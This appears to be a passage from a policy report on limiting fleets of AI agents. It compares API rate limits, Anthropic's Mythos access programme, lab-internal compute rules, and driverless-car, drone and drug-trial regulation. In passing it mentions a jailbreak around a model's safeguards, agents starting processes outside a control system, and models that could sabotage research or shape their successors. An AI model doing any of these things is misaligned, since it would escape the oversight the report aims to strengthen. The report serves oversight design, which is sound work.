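About 12% of the 1.5 million agents ever posted or commented. The true share is probably lower, because the homepage later showed more than 2.8 million agents (*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, 2026). A cap of 200,000 would have turned away most sign-ups if it applied to registered agents, but would never have had any effect if it applied only to active ones.

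Neither number is a good measure of how active each agent was. In a sample from the first 12 days, *Behind the Prompt* (2026) found that 39% of agents had posted at most once, while 7% had posted more than 20 times. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account with 6,384 posts in 15 days, an average of more than 400 a day. A cap on agents would have counted that account as one agent, whereas a limit of 50 posts a day would have held it to 750 posts over the same period.

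Moltbook is an extreme case, since registration was free and unverified. A register with fees and identity checks would attract fewer idle or false entries, but it still might not reveal who is acting. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) collected two months of data from the site and could not determine whether a given agent was working by itself, was following a person's directions or was a person.

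### An action cap with a reporting duty

A regulator could cap actions and require deployers to report how many instances they run. For the web agent, the regulator might allow 100,000 purchases a day and require a weekly report of the average and peak number of instances, including sub-agents, for each underlying model.

The report would give the regulator information that a purchase count does not. If one model received a faulty update, the regulator would know whether 2% or 90% of the fleet depended on it. If instances rose from 1,000 to 20,000 while purchases stayed level, the regulator could ask what the extra agents were doing, and might learn that they were flooding websites with searches. A vague definition is also less of a problem for a report than for a cap. Disagreement about whether a three-second sub-agent counts would make a statistic less precise, but under an instance cap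 the answer could determine whether a company had broken the law.

Deployers might report too few instances. A developer's token records would provide a rough check, since a deployer that reports the same number of instances but uses ten times as many tokens would need to explain the difference.

Kaptein and colleagues outline a control system that could support such a rule within one company. When an agent is registered, the system records its owner, its purpose and a digital fingerprint of its instructions and tools. Before each action, the system checks whether the company's policies allow it. A shared ledger records relevant facts about all the company's agents, so a decision about one can depend on what the others have done. The ledger could keep a running total of purchases, and the system could refuse the 100,001st purchase.

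The design is conceptual, and Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments. The design assumes that agents act only through channels the system controls, but an agent that can write and run code might start another process outside them. Companies that rent agents may receive logs only after the agents have acted, which would be enough for a report on instances but too late to enforce a cap. A limit covering several companies would require a common ledger or a separate quota for each company.

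The same paper suggests limiting the expected number of violations instead of the number of actions. The system would estimate the chance that each task breaks a rule and keep the sum across the fleet below a fixed budget. With a budget of 0.1 serious harms a day, the web agent could do 100,000 tasks if the risk per task were one in a million, but only 10,000 if it were one in 100,000. This would limit expected harm directly, but it would require a reliable estimate of that risk.

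## Limits that AI agents already meet

AI agents already face limits, though none were designed to cap the number of agents. AI companies restrict how much each customer can use a model, mainly to manage capacity and prevent abuse. Anthropic has also restricted who may use its strongest models, and an academic conference now limits how many papers each author may submit. Other limits would apply to the companies' own use of AI, requiring them either to reserve most of their computing power for customers or to wait before using a new model in research.

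### Commercial rate limits

A company that rents a model usually reaches it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. An agent sends a request each time it needs the model to choose its next step, so a limit on requests slows the agent.

Anthropic's *Rate limits* gives separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute for each class of model. A customer on the lowest of the three standard tiers may send Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 a combined 4,000 requests and 500,000 input tokens a minute, and a customer on the highest may send 13,000 requests and 4 million input tokens. Text that the model rereads from its cache doesn't count toward the input token limit, so the 100-turn session in the earlier example would use about 100,000 tokens of the limit instead of 5 million.

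Anthropic refills a customer's request allowance continuously instead of resetting it every minute, and may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second. If 30 agents each send one request in the same second, some requests can fail even though the customer has used only half of its allowance for that minute.

A customer that exceeds a rate limit gets an error message, often with the number of seconds to wait. OpenAI's *Rate limits* advises customers to lengthen the wait after each failure and to add a random delay, so that many programs don't all retry at once. Failed requests count towards the limit, so constantly resending them doesn't work. This discourages the behaviour that made the overloaded booking site worse in the earlier queue example. A customer that reaches its monthly spending limit at Anthropic loses access until the first day of the next month unless it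 obtains a higher limit.

Customers can do more as they spend more or build up a longer history. Google also makes them wait a few days or weeks after their first payment.

| Provider | What moves a customer up | Monthly spending limit, from lowest to highest standard paid tier |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Usage history and account standing | $500 to $200,000 |
| OpenAI | Total credit purchases of $5, $100 and $500 | $500 to $200,000 |
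| Google | $100 paid and 3 days since the first payment, then $1,000 and 30 days | $250 to $100,000 or more |

OpenAI and Google raise customers' rate limits automatically. Anthropic's customers can request higher limits once they use at least half of their current ones, according to the company's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*.

OpenAI also limits how fast a customer's traffic may grow. As a rule of thumb, a customer that has reached 1 million input tokens a minute should increase its traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, it would take about two and a half hours to reach 40 million, the limit for OpenAI's Astra model on the highest tier. This works like a staged cap in which the only condition for moving to the next stage is that enough time has passed.

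The closest thing to a limit on the number of agents is Anthropic's rule for Managed Agents, its service for hosting them. An organisation may make up to 300 requests a minute to create agents, sessions or working environments. This limits how quickly a customer can start agents, but the number running at once also depends on how long each session lasts. If every request starts a session, up to 3,000 can run at once when sessions last ten minutes, and up to 18,000 when they last an hour.

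### Why rate limits are not yet safety limits

Rate limits are partly meant to protect against abuse. Anthropic starts new customers on lower limits to prevent fraud and abuse. OpenAI gives the example of an attacker who floods the API with requests to disrupt it. It also suggests that customers limit their own users, review anyone who exceeds the limit, and consider letting only trusted users automate social media posts.

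The published conditions for getting a higher usage limit have little to do with how safely a customer's agents behave. A company that has bought $500 of credit from OpenAI qualifies for usage of up to $200,000 a month. It doesn't first have to show that its agents have a record of making purchases safely. OpenAI might cut off a customer whose agents did serious damage, but only if it found out.

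The limits also apply to each organisation separately. If a provider's number of customers doubles, the total work its agents may do also doubles, as long as the provider has enough chips. A business can also use several providers and get a separate allowance from each.

A fixed spending limit also allows more agent work as models become cheaper. If each errand by the web agent costs 80 cents in tokens, a budget of $200,000 a month pays for 250,000 errands, or about 8,300 a day. After another year of price falls at the rate Epoch AI estimated, the same budget would pay for about 108,000 a day, more than the whole fleet completed under the original cap of 1,000 agents. At one serious harm per million errands, the expected number of serious harms would rise from one every four months to about three a month.

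A regulator could still use these quotas. Ansari describes rate limiting as a regulatory chokepoint, because changing a quota changes how much work models can do and requires no new infrastructure. To turn quotas into a safety limit, a regulator would have to tie increases to evidence such as incident records, and add up a deployer's use across providers. It would also need a way to deal with deployers that run models on their own hardware, where no provider's quota applies.

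### The Claude Mythos access cap

In April 2026, Anthropic limited the use of Claude Mythos Preview to organisations it chose. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws in software, including one that had survived in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years, and attackers could have used the same ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, that would use the model for defence. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

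This access cap did little to limit volume. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which would buy about 4 trillion input tokens at the post-preview price of $25 per million. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June.

Anthropic soon proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to its Mythos model, for a total of around 120. The White House opposed this, according to a Wall Street Journal report that AFP summarised in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*. Officials reportedly had security concerns and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them all without hindering the government's own use of the model. Anthropic told reporters that "compute is not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*).

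The two reported reasons justify different limits. If the danger is misuse by an intruder or a dishonest employee, each extra organisation adds some risk, so it makes sense to limit how many have access. Even the original group may have been hard to secure, since Anthropic was investigating a report that a few people in a private online forum had gained access. If the problem is a shortage of chips, a rate cap would fit better, because ten heavy users can take up more capacity than 120 light ones.

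The government wanted to restrict access to Mythos, but it was also a potential user. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported that some agencies wanted the model even though the Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic. Civilian departments such as Energy and Treasury could use it to find weak points in the electric grid and the financial system.

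On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, over twice the number in the reported proposal. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic said that it had worked closely with the US government beforehand, but didn't explain how they had settled the earlier objections.

Anthropic had since released two newer models, Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners and Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, for the public. The dispute took a different form on 12 June, when the government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the national security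 concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It argued that the technique revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including customers the rule didn't target, because it had no reliable way to check every user's nationality (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026). Any access cap has this weakness if the seller can't tell who qualifies.

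More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, in a letter saying it had "taken the best models away from defenders" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said the restriction shortened the time security teams had to strengthen their systems before attackers learned to make full use of such models. These critics wanted access, but the drawback they identify is real. Limiting the use of a model that can both find and exploit flaws can leave more flaws unrepaired.

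Late in June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. The group reportedly had around 100 members, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

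### Access to Mythos 5.2

The current model, Mythos 5.2, is still available only to vetted users. Life scientists apply through one programme and security professionals through another, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out. The security programme has three tiers:

| Tier | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals doing defensive security work | No default limit |
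| Red Team Access | Organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test security | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 |

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Members of Project Glasswing move into this tier.

The rules now limit the number of people within an organisation but not the number of organisations. If a company on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its limit, for example by adding a 76th person under Red Team Access, the whole company loses its special access until it is back within the limit. This is harsher than an ordinary rate limit, under which only the excess requests fail.

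A company also needs separate approval to use this access in work for its customers. Anthropic currently considers only services and products in which those customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. This makes it harder to get around the cap by reselling access. But like other access caps, the programme doesn't limit how many agents each approved person may run, so only the ordinary usage limits apply.

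### Limits set by recipients

People who receive agents' work can limit how much they accept without knowing how many agents produced it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for its 2027 edition that allow each author at most five submissions. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says it did so because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but their submissions are public and carry their names, and each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work.

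The conference's two previous editions drew about 800 submissions. In November 2026 its public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665, more than twice as many, despite the new rules. The limit applies to each author, so the total can still rise if more people submit. There might have been even more papers without the limit, but the totals alone can't show how many.

The limit discourages researchers from signing many papers. If it counts every paper an author signs, ten researchers who work alone can submit 50 papers between them, but only five if all ten sign each one. The video requirement takes up human time that extra agents can't easily replace if the author has to understand the work to explain it.

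A conference's limit on submissions per author is much easier to check than a cap on agents, because the committee only has to count papers and names, however many agents an author used. But the limit protects only that conference's reviewers, since authors who reach it can send their other papers elsewhere.

### Limits inside AI laboratories

A cap on agents sold to customers would not cover the agents that a laboratory uses to develop its next model. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* tentatively proposes restrictions on this work. The concern behind them is that AI could speed up AI research, producing more capable systems that speed it up further, before people learn to control them.

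One proposal would require a laboratory to use at least a set share of its computing power, 70% in the example, to run models for outside customers. At least another share, perhaps 25%, would go to safety research whose results and code the laboratory must publish, with limited exceptions. The publication rule is meant to discourage cheating, because a laboratory that secretly used this share to make its models more capable would pay the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors. This would leave at most 5% for other research, including training, experiments and the agents that help with them.

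This would limit AI labour in the laboratory to a share of the company's hardware, not to a fixed number of workers. Suppose a company has enough hardware for 7 million digital workers, Epoch AI's central estimate for a company like OpenAI in late 2025. Five per cent of that hardware could support 350,000 workers if the company did no training or experiments with it. If the company's capacity to run agents then grew 4.6-fold in a year, the same 5% could support about 1.6 million.

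The proposal could also work against a deployment volume cap, because it pushes computing power towards the customers whose agents such a cap would limit. Suppose a regulator allowed a company to use only 40% of its chips to serve customers, and also required that serving customers make up at least 70% of the company's computing. The company could then use about 17% of its chips internally and would have to leave about 43% idle. The two policies address different dangers, and a government that wanted both would have to set their limits together.

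Laboratories could also get around the 70% rule. An outside customer could use its access to generate training data and send it back to the laboratory, so the work would count as external while helping to build the next model. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that laboratories agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data, and that auditors with extensive access check what the computing power is actually used for.

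Its alternative proposal would let a laboratory use a model to conduct or assist AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule does not limit the number of copies, so a laboratory could run a million copies of any model that old. The models it used for research would always be at least nine months behind its newest work.

That delay could still matter, because it would postpone the point at which models can sabotage research or shape their successors to share their aims. The public would also probably get to use a model before it took part in internal research, giving society more time to respond. The AI Futures Project expects the rule to slow progress more at high levels of capability, and the computing shares to slow it more at lower ones. It considers the slowdown at high levels more valuable, because the risks are greater by then. But auditors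 would have to decide what counts as AI research, and whether to make exceptions for testing and safety work.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a much shorter delay than the nine months in the AI Futures Project's example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making models more capable. The wait gives Anthropic time to look for problems, but it doesn't limit how many copies can start work afterwards. A laboratory could limit the damage from an undetected fault by starting with a few copies and adding more in stages.

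## Fleet-size permits for driverless cars and drones

Driverless cars and delivery drones resemble AI agents in that many machines run the same software, so its strengths and flaws can be repeated across thousands of them. California's driverless car rules don't cap a company's fleet in advance, but the state can shrink the fleet after something goes wrong. For drones, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a closer review of operators that want larger fleets, and it also seems to propose a maximum size that no review would raise. A threshold that triggers a review looks the most useful of these designs for AI agents, but it would need changes because agents have no number plates and a company can add thousands of them in minutes.

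### California's three phases

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. A hearing paper from the California State Assembly (2026) describes the rules as the most significant update since the DMV first permitted driverless testing and deployment in April 2018. The rules also allow vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), which the state had excluded, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

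A company must go through three phases to run vehicles without a driver, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). In the deployment phase, the company operates outside a testing programme, for example as a robotaxi service.

| Phase | In the driver's seat | Miles needed first, light vehicle | Miles needed first, heavy vehicle |
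|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | A trained test driver | None on public roads | None on public roads |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | 50,000 with a safety driver | 500,000 with a safety driver |
| Driverless deployment | Nobody | 50,000 more without a driver | 500,000 more without a driver |

The DMV requires more test miles for vehicles that could do more damage if they made a mistake. A robotaxi company needs at least 100,000 test miles before it can launch, and a driverless truck company needs a million. Vehicles with a top speed of 25 miles an hour or less need only 10,000 miles per phase.

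The company has to spread its test miles across the "operational design domain", meaning the roads, weather and hours in which it intends the system to drive. It can't collect all 50,000 miles in a quiet suburb and then start service downtown. The company can collect the miles as fast as it likes, so ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day would reach 50,000 in 50 days, and 100 cars would take five days.

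The rules don't limit the size of a test fleet either. Under the California DMV's testing rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company pays $3,600 for a permit that covers its first ten vehicles, and $50 for each further group of up to ten. A permit for 1,000 test cars would cost $8,550, far less than the cars themselves. Test fleets probably stay small because companies can't charge the public for rides during testing, so every extra car costs money and earns nothing. In the first phase, each car also needs a paid driver.

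### The safety case and what it leaves out

At each phase the company must also describe its safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the driving system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. The description must cover what happens when a part or program fails, and whether the system drives safely when nothing has failed. It must also cover risks particular to AI, cybersecurity and daily operations, including the staff who help the cars remotely.

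The DMV doesn't ask for all the underlying evidence because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, that evidence could be highly technical and voluminous. The DMV also says that no single safety standard covers automated driving systems, so companies choose their own standards and explain how their evidence meets them. The DMV may consult outside experts, but a reviewer who sees only a description depends a good deal on the company's honesty and on knowing what to ask.

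California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company with a deployment permit to get new approval for certain changes, including new geographic areas, new types of road, new vehicle models, different operating hours and an increase in top speed of more than 15 miles an hour. For each application, a light-vehicle company must provide an updated safety case and drive at least 25,000 test miles, while a heavy-vehicle company must drive 250,000.

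Under this permit, a company that starts with 50 cars can grow to 5,000 of the same model in the same places, because a larger fleet isn't on the list of changes that require a new application. The safety case may include a non-binding forecast of fleet size. The company must tell local authorities how many vehicles it will test before driverless testing begins, but before deployment it must tell them where and when its vehicles will run, not how many there will be. Robotaxi companies must also meet the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, which Covington notes are unchanged by the new rules.

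Software updates aren't on the list either. A company has to report each vehicle's software version when it applies to test, but it can later change the software of its whole deployed fleet without a new permit. It even has to promise to make any updates that safety requires. This makes sense, because a fix for a dangerous fault shouldn't have to wait for months of paperwork, but it means the software on the road may differ a lot from the software that was tested.

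### What companies have to report

Companies that test vehicles send the DMV monthly reports on miles driven, system failures and hard braking. If they test without a driver, they also report each time a vehicle stops in a traffic lane and needs a person to drive or retrieve it. These reports let the DMV calculate incidents per mile, so a large fleet doesn't look dangerous merely because it drives more.

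The DMV has dropped the disengagement report, in which companies reported every deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones. The DMV concluded that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, and now counts a test driver's takeover only when a malfunction stopped the system from doing its job reliably. A regulator of AI agents could easily make the same mistake by counting every time a person stopped an agent. A deployer with attentive staff would then look worse than one whose staff never checked.

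For each stopped vehicle, the company must also report whether any of its other vehicles were stuck within 50 metres at the same time, blocking a lane. This is a simple test for correlated failure. Ten cars that stall together can close a street to fire engines, which is more serious than the nuisance of ten separate stalls over a month. A weekly report on AI agents could include a similar measure, such as the number of instances that failed in the same way within the same hour.

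### The power to shrink a fleet

If a problem doesn't justify suspending a company's permit, the DMV can impose a narrower restriction. It can reduce the number of vehicles the company runs each day in a given area, limit where or when they drive, or require a test driver or support worker in the car. It can also limit their speed and the weather they drive in.

The DMV can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". The rules define this as a substantial likelihood that somebody will suffer a severe injury, or that a severe injury will get worse, unless operations stop or shrink before an investigation can finish. The DMV can therefore act before anyone is hurt and before it knows the cause. The company may ask for a hearing within five days, and the DMV must hold one within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

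To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has dealt with the problem. Once the DMV is satisfied, it must lift the restriction. The restriction is therefore a kind of gate, but one that applies after a failure rather than before an expansion. The restriction provisions give no formula for how far to cut a fleet or how quickly it may grow back.

In November 2026 the DMV used its power against Waymo, which runs robotaxis in 15 US cities. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass highway patrol cars on Highway 280 while officers were holding back traffic. The DMV found that Waymo's cars kept driving into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures.

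From 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. The restriction applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so Waymo can't run driverless freeway trips as tests either. It will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo emphasised that the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collision, but the definition of an imminent hazard doesn't require either.

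The order limited where the cars could drive, not how many there could be. A hypothetical example shows why this makes sense. Suppose a company gives 10,000 rides a day, 1,000 of them on freeways, and its cars enter closed freeway construction zones four times a month. Halving the fleet would eliminate about 5,000 rides a day and still leave about two of these entries a month. Barring the cars from freeways would prevent all four and eliminate at most 1,000 rides a day, or fewer if some trips could use city streets.

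A smaller fleet would be the better remedy if the problem were the number of cars, for instance if so many waited outside a stadium that ambulances couldn't get through. The DMV can also reduce the daily fleet in one area without reducing it in the rest of the city.

Waymo went further than the order required and stopped freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had made Waymo halt freeway rides in California. If cars in different cities run the same software, a fault that appears in one city probably exists in the others, and an order from a single state can have national effects.

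### The FAA's drone proposal

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would govern drones that fly beyond the operator's visual line of sight. An operator would need either a permit or a certificate. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the permit as suitable for lower-risk operations of limited scale, including package delivery, farming and training. The certificate would cover larger, riskier or more complex operations and require a more thorough FAA review.

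The permit limit for package delivery is reportedly 100 aircraft. A delivery company could operate more under the certificate if it satisfied the FAA that it could run a larger operation safely. According to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, the certificate would also cover operations that are riskier because the aircraft are bigger, heavier or faster.

Some operators might face a fixed cap. Woolpert's *Part 108*, the company's guide for its aerial survey clients, describes a limit of 25 aircraft, apparently for survey work, that stays the same even if the operator has a certificate. The certificate would let the operator fly drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) and fly over more densely populated areas, but the operator would have to accept background checks, limits on working hours and mandatory rest for its crews.

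The proposal is not yet law. An executive order set a deadline of 2 April 2026 for the final rule, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), but the FAA missed it. The FAA sent the rule to the White House for review on 10 July without publishing its contents (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule was still under review on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). It is therefore unclear whether the final rule keeps the fleet limits.

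### What vehicles have that AI agents lack

All of these rules rely on facts about vehicles that don't hold for AI agents. A car has a number plate, a known owner and a location. Since July 2026, California police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue the company a notice recording the plate, time and place, which the company must normally send to the DMV within 72 hours. However, a shop that receives fifty strange orders may see only customer accounts and network addresses, which don't show whether an agent placed the orders or which company was running it.

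Vehicle fleets also grow slowly. A company that wants another 1,000 cars has to buy them, equip them and find somewhere to park them, which gives the DMV time to review several monthly reports. A deployer with enough computing power can start another 1,000 agent instances in minutes, so its fleet of agents might grow a hundredfold between monthly reports.

Test-mile requirements are hard to adapt to agents for a similar reason. The hypothetical web agent does 100,000 tasks a day under its cap of 1,000 instances, so it would meet a requirement of 50,000 test tasks in half a day. Such a short test would show little about how it handles a holiday sale or a new type of fraud. A gate for agents would need both a minimum period and a minimum number of tasks, and the deployer would have to spread the tasks across different shops, payment methods and kinds of customer.

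The sequence of phases applies better to AI agents. For the web agent, a person could at first approve every purchase, like a safety driver. The agent could then buy things without approval in a free trial, and only later become a commercial service. A ban on charging during the trial would discourage the deployer from making it larger than necessary, though a well-funded company might run a large trial to win customers.

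The equivalent of a road or district would be a website, a tool or a type of transaction. If the web agent kept buying tickets from fake sellers, a regulator could bar it from buying tickets on resale sites but still let it book hotels. As with Waymo, this would prevent more of the harm and less of the useful work than halving the fleet would.

Under California's emergency rules, a police or fire official can tell a driverless-car company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. A bank whose systems were failing could similarly ask deployers to keep their AI agents away. Deployers would need a way to check that the request was genuine, or anyone could send a fake request to keep agents away from a competitor's website.

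### A fixed ceiling on agents

With a fixed ceiling, like the 25-drone limit that Woolpert describes, everyone knows the number in advance. The regulator doesn't have to judge anyone's safety case, and the limit is already in place when the first serious failure happens. A fixed ceiling could suit AI agents whose failures might be irreversible, at least until someone can say what evidence would justify a larger fleet.

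A ceiling of this kind, like a commercial rate limit, applies to each operator rather than to the total number of agents. If 500 deployers each ran 1,000 web agents on the same model, one faulty update could affect 500,000 agents. To limit correlated failure, the regulator would also have to cap the number of agents running on each model, which only the model's developer could track.

A cap on the number of agents would also go out of date as agents got faster, which is less of a problem with drones because each has a top speed and a maximum load. A ceiling on purchases would avoid this, but a deployer with two years of excellent results would still get the same limit as a new one, and so would have less reason to spend money on becoming safer.

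### A ceiling that triggers a review

A review threshold lets small deployers start easily and lets the regulator focus on those that could do the most damage. The FAA's use of several triggers is worth copying because it partly addresses the objection that a single powerful agent can be more dangerous than a million weak ones. A regulator could review any deployer that wants to run more than 1,000 instances, as well as any that wants to run ten with access to a power grid.

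The main drawback is that deployers may avoid crossing the threshold. A deployer with 1,000 agents might stop growing or set up a second company with another 1,000. Splitting a drone business means duplicating staff and premises, but splitting an agent business may take little more than a new account. To prevent deployers from avoiding the threshold by splitting, the regulator would have to count all the agents under common ownership together.

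Reviews also take time and skilled people. California's DMV has 30 business days just to tell a company whether its deployment application is complete. If thousands of deployers crossed the threshold in a year, the regulator would either delay safe deployers or approve applications without reading them properly. To avoid this, it could set the threshold high enough to review each case carefully, or review developers first and let deployers rely on part of that review.

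A safety case for a large fleet of agents, unlike a car company's, would need to show how the deployer counts its instances, including sub-agents, and how quickly it can stop them all. It should also show that the deployer has enough people to deal with problems. California requires driverless car companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, which in practice keeps a fleet from far outgrowing its support staff.

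The same idea could work for agents. Suppose each web agent asks for human help once every ten hours, and one employee can handle 50 requests an hour. A fleet of 1,000 agents then produces 100 requests an hour and needs two employees on duty, while a fleet of 100,000 needs 200. A correlated failure would still overwhelm these staff. If all 1,000 agents asked for help at once, two employees would need ten hours to answer them, so the deployer would also need a way to pause the whole fleet.

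### A ceiling imposed after a failure

A ceiling imposed after a failure does not restrict careful companies, and it is based on evidence of what went wrong. It also sensibly requires the company to prove that it has fixed the problem. But someone has to suffer the failure and someone has to notice it before the ceiling can be imposed. Waymo's cars made their mistakes on public roads, where a driver filmed one of them. By contrast, when an AI agent buys from a fraudulent seller, its user may blame the shop or not notice at all.

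Speed is a bigger difficulty. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, most of the agents involved joined within ten hours. An official who needed a few days to gather evidence and issue an order would have been too late. A permit for agents would have to include an automatic restriction. For example, it might require a deployer to drop from 1,000 instances to 100 after two serious harms in a week, and to stay there until it had explained them.

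Automatic restrictions would sometimes apply to a fleet that was only unlucky. At one serious harm per million tasks, the web agent's 700,000 tasks a week cause 0.7 serious harms on average. If these are independent, the chance of two or more in a given week is about 16%, so a fleet that just met society's safety standard would trigger a two-harm limit about eight times a year. A four-harm limit would restrict that fleet by chance only about once every three or four years, but it would take longer to restrict an agent that had become more dangerous.

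California can manage without setting a ceiling on fleet size in advance partly because cars are expensive, which slows growth. The same design can't do much on its own if a fleet of agents can grow from 1,000 to 100,000 before anyone discovers the first failure. A regulator of agents would probably need both a review threshold to slow growth and the power to reduce a fleet if the review missed something.

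### When an update changes the whole fleet

For both cars and agents, none of these designs by itself deals with software changes after a permit is granted. A company earns its permit with one version of its software and may then run another. The change can be larger with agents, because a deployer can replace the entire model behind its fleet and keep the product's name. If the developer makes the change, the deployer may not know about it.

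A regulator could apply the cap to each model as well as to the deployer. Suppose the web agent's deployer has earned a rise from 1,000 instances to 5,000 and wants to switch to a new model. The regulator could let 1,000 instances use the new model while the other 4,000 stayed on the old one, and allow the rest to switch after the new model had passed the same gate. Until then, a serious fault in the new model would affect a fifth of the fleet.

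Running two versions can also limit how much of a fleet a recall takes out of service. California's DMV can immediately suspend vehicles that are subject to an open federal recall of their driving system, but only those vehicles. If every car runs the same faulty version, the DMV can suspend the whole fleet. Similarly, a deployer with agents on two different models could switch off one group and keep serving some customers with the other, provided the models didn't share the fault.

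The drawback is that improvements spread more slowly, including those that make agents safer. If an update closes a security hole, keeping 4,000 instances on the old version leaves them open to attack. The regulator would have to exempt urgent fixes and small changes, and decide what counts as small. Changing a few words in an agent's instructions can alter its behaviour more than a technical update to the model, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. A more practical rule might let deployers make urgent fixes at once but require them to report each one within a day, along with any change in the failure rate.

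## Staged exposure and supply limits in drug regulation

A drug company has to produce evidence before it exposes more people to a new drug, while California's car rules don't require this of a robotaxi fleet already in service. Staged trials catch many common side effects but are usually too small to reveal rare ones. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports after approval, and for some drugs they also limit who can get them or how much factories may make. For AI agents, the most useful lessons are to fix the stopping rule before a rollout begins and to keep a comparison group. The main warning is that delay can also cause deaths.

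### Trial phases

In the United States, a new drug usually goes through three phases of human trials before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell it.

| Phase | Usual number of people | Main question | Usual length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 80 | How does the body handle the drug, and what side effects appear as the dose rises? | Several months | About 70% |
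| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work, and what are the common short-term side effects? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |

The questions and numbers of people for each phase come from eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, the federal rule that defines the phases. The lengths and success rates come from FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research. At those rates, 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs entering phase 1 get through phase 3. About three-quarters drop out before more than a few hundred people have taken them.

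The company decides whether to start the next phase, but the FDA can stop it. The agency has 30 days to review the company's application before the first human trial. It can later impose a clinical hold, an order that delays or suspends a trial. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* explains that during a hold the company may not recruit anyone new and must normally take existing patients off the drug. The FDA can give the order by telephone, but must explain it in writing within 30 days. The trial resumes only when the agency tells the company it may.

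Two of the FDA's reasons for putting a drug trial on hold would also make sense for AI agents. The FDA can stop a phase 2 or 3 trial whose design clearly can't meet its stated goals, so that a company can't expose people to a risk and learn nothing. It can also object to giving every participant a drug at the same time if the drug might cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction. Starting 1,000 copies of an untried agent in the same minute carries a similar risk.

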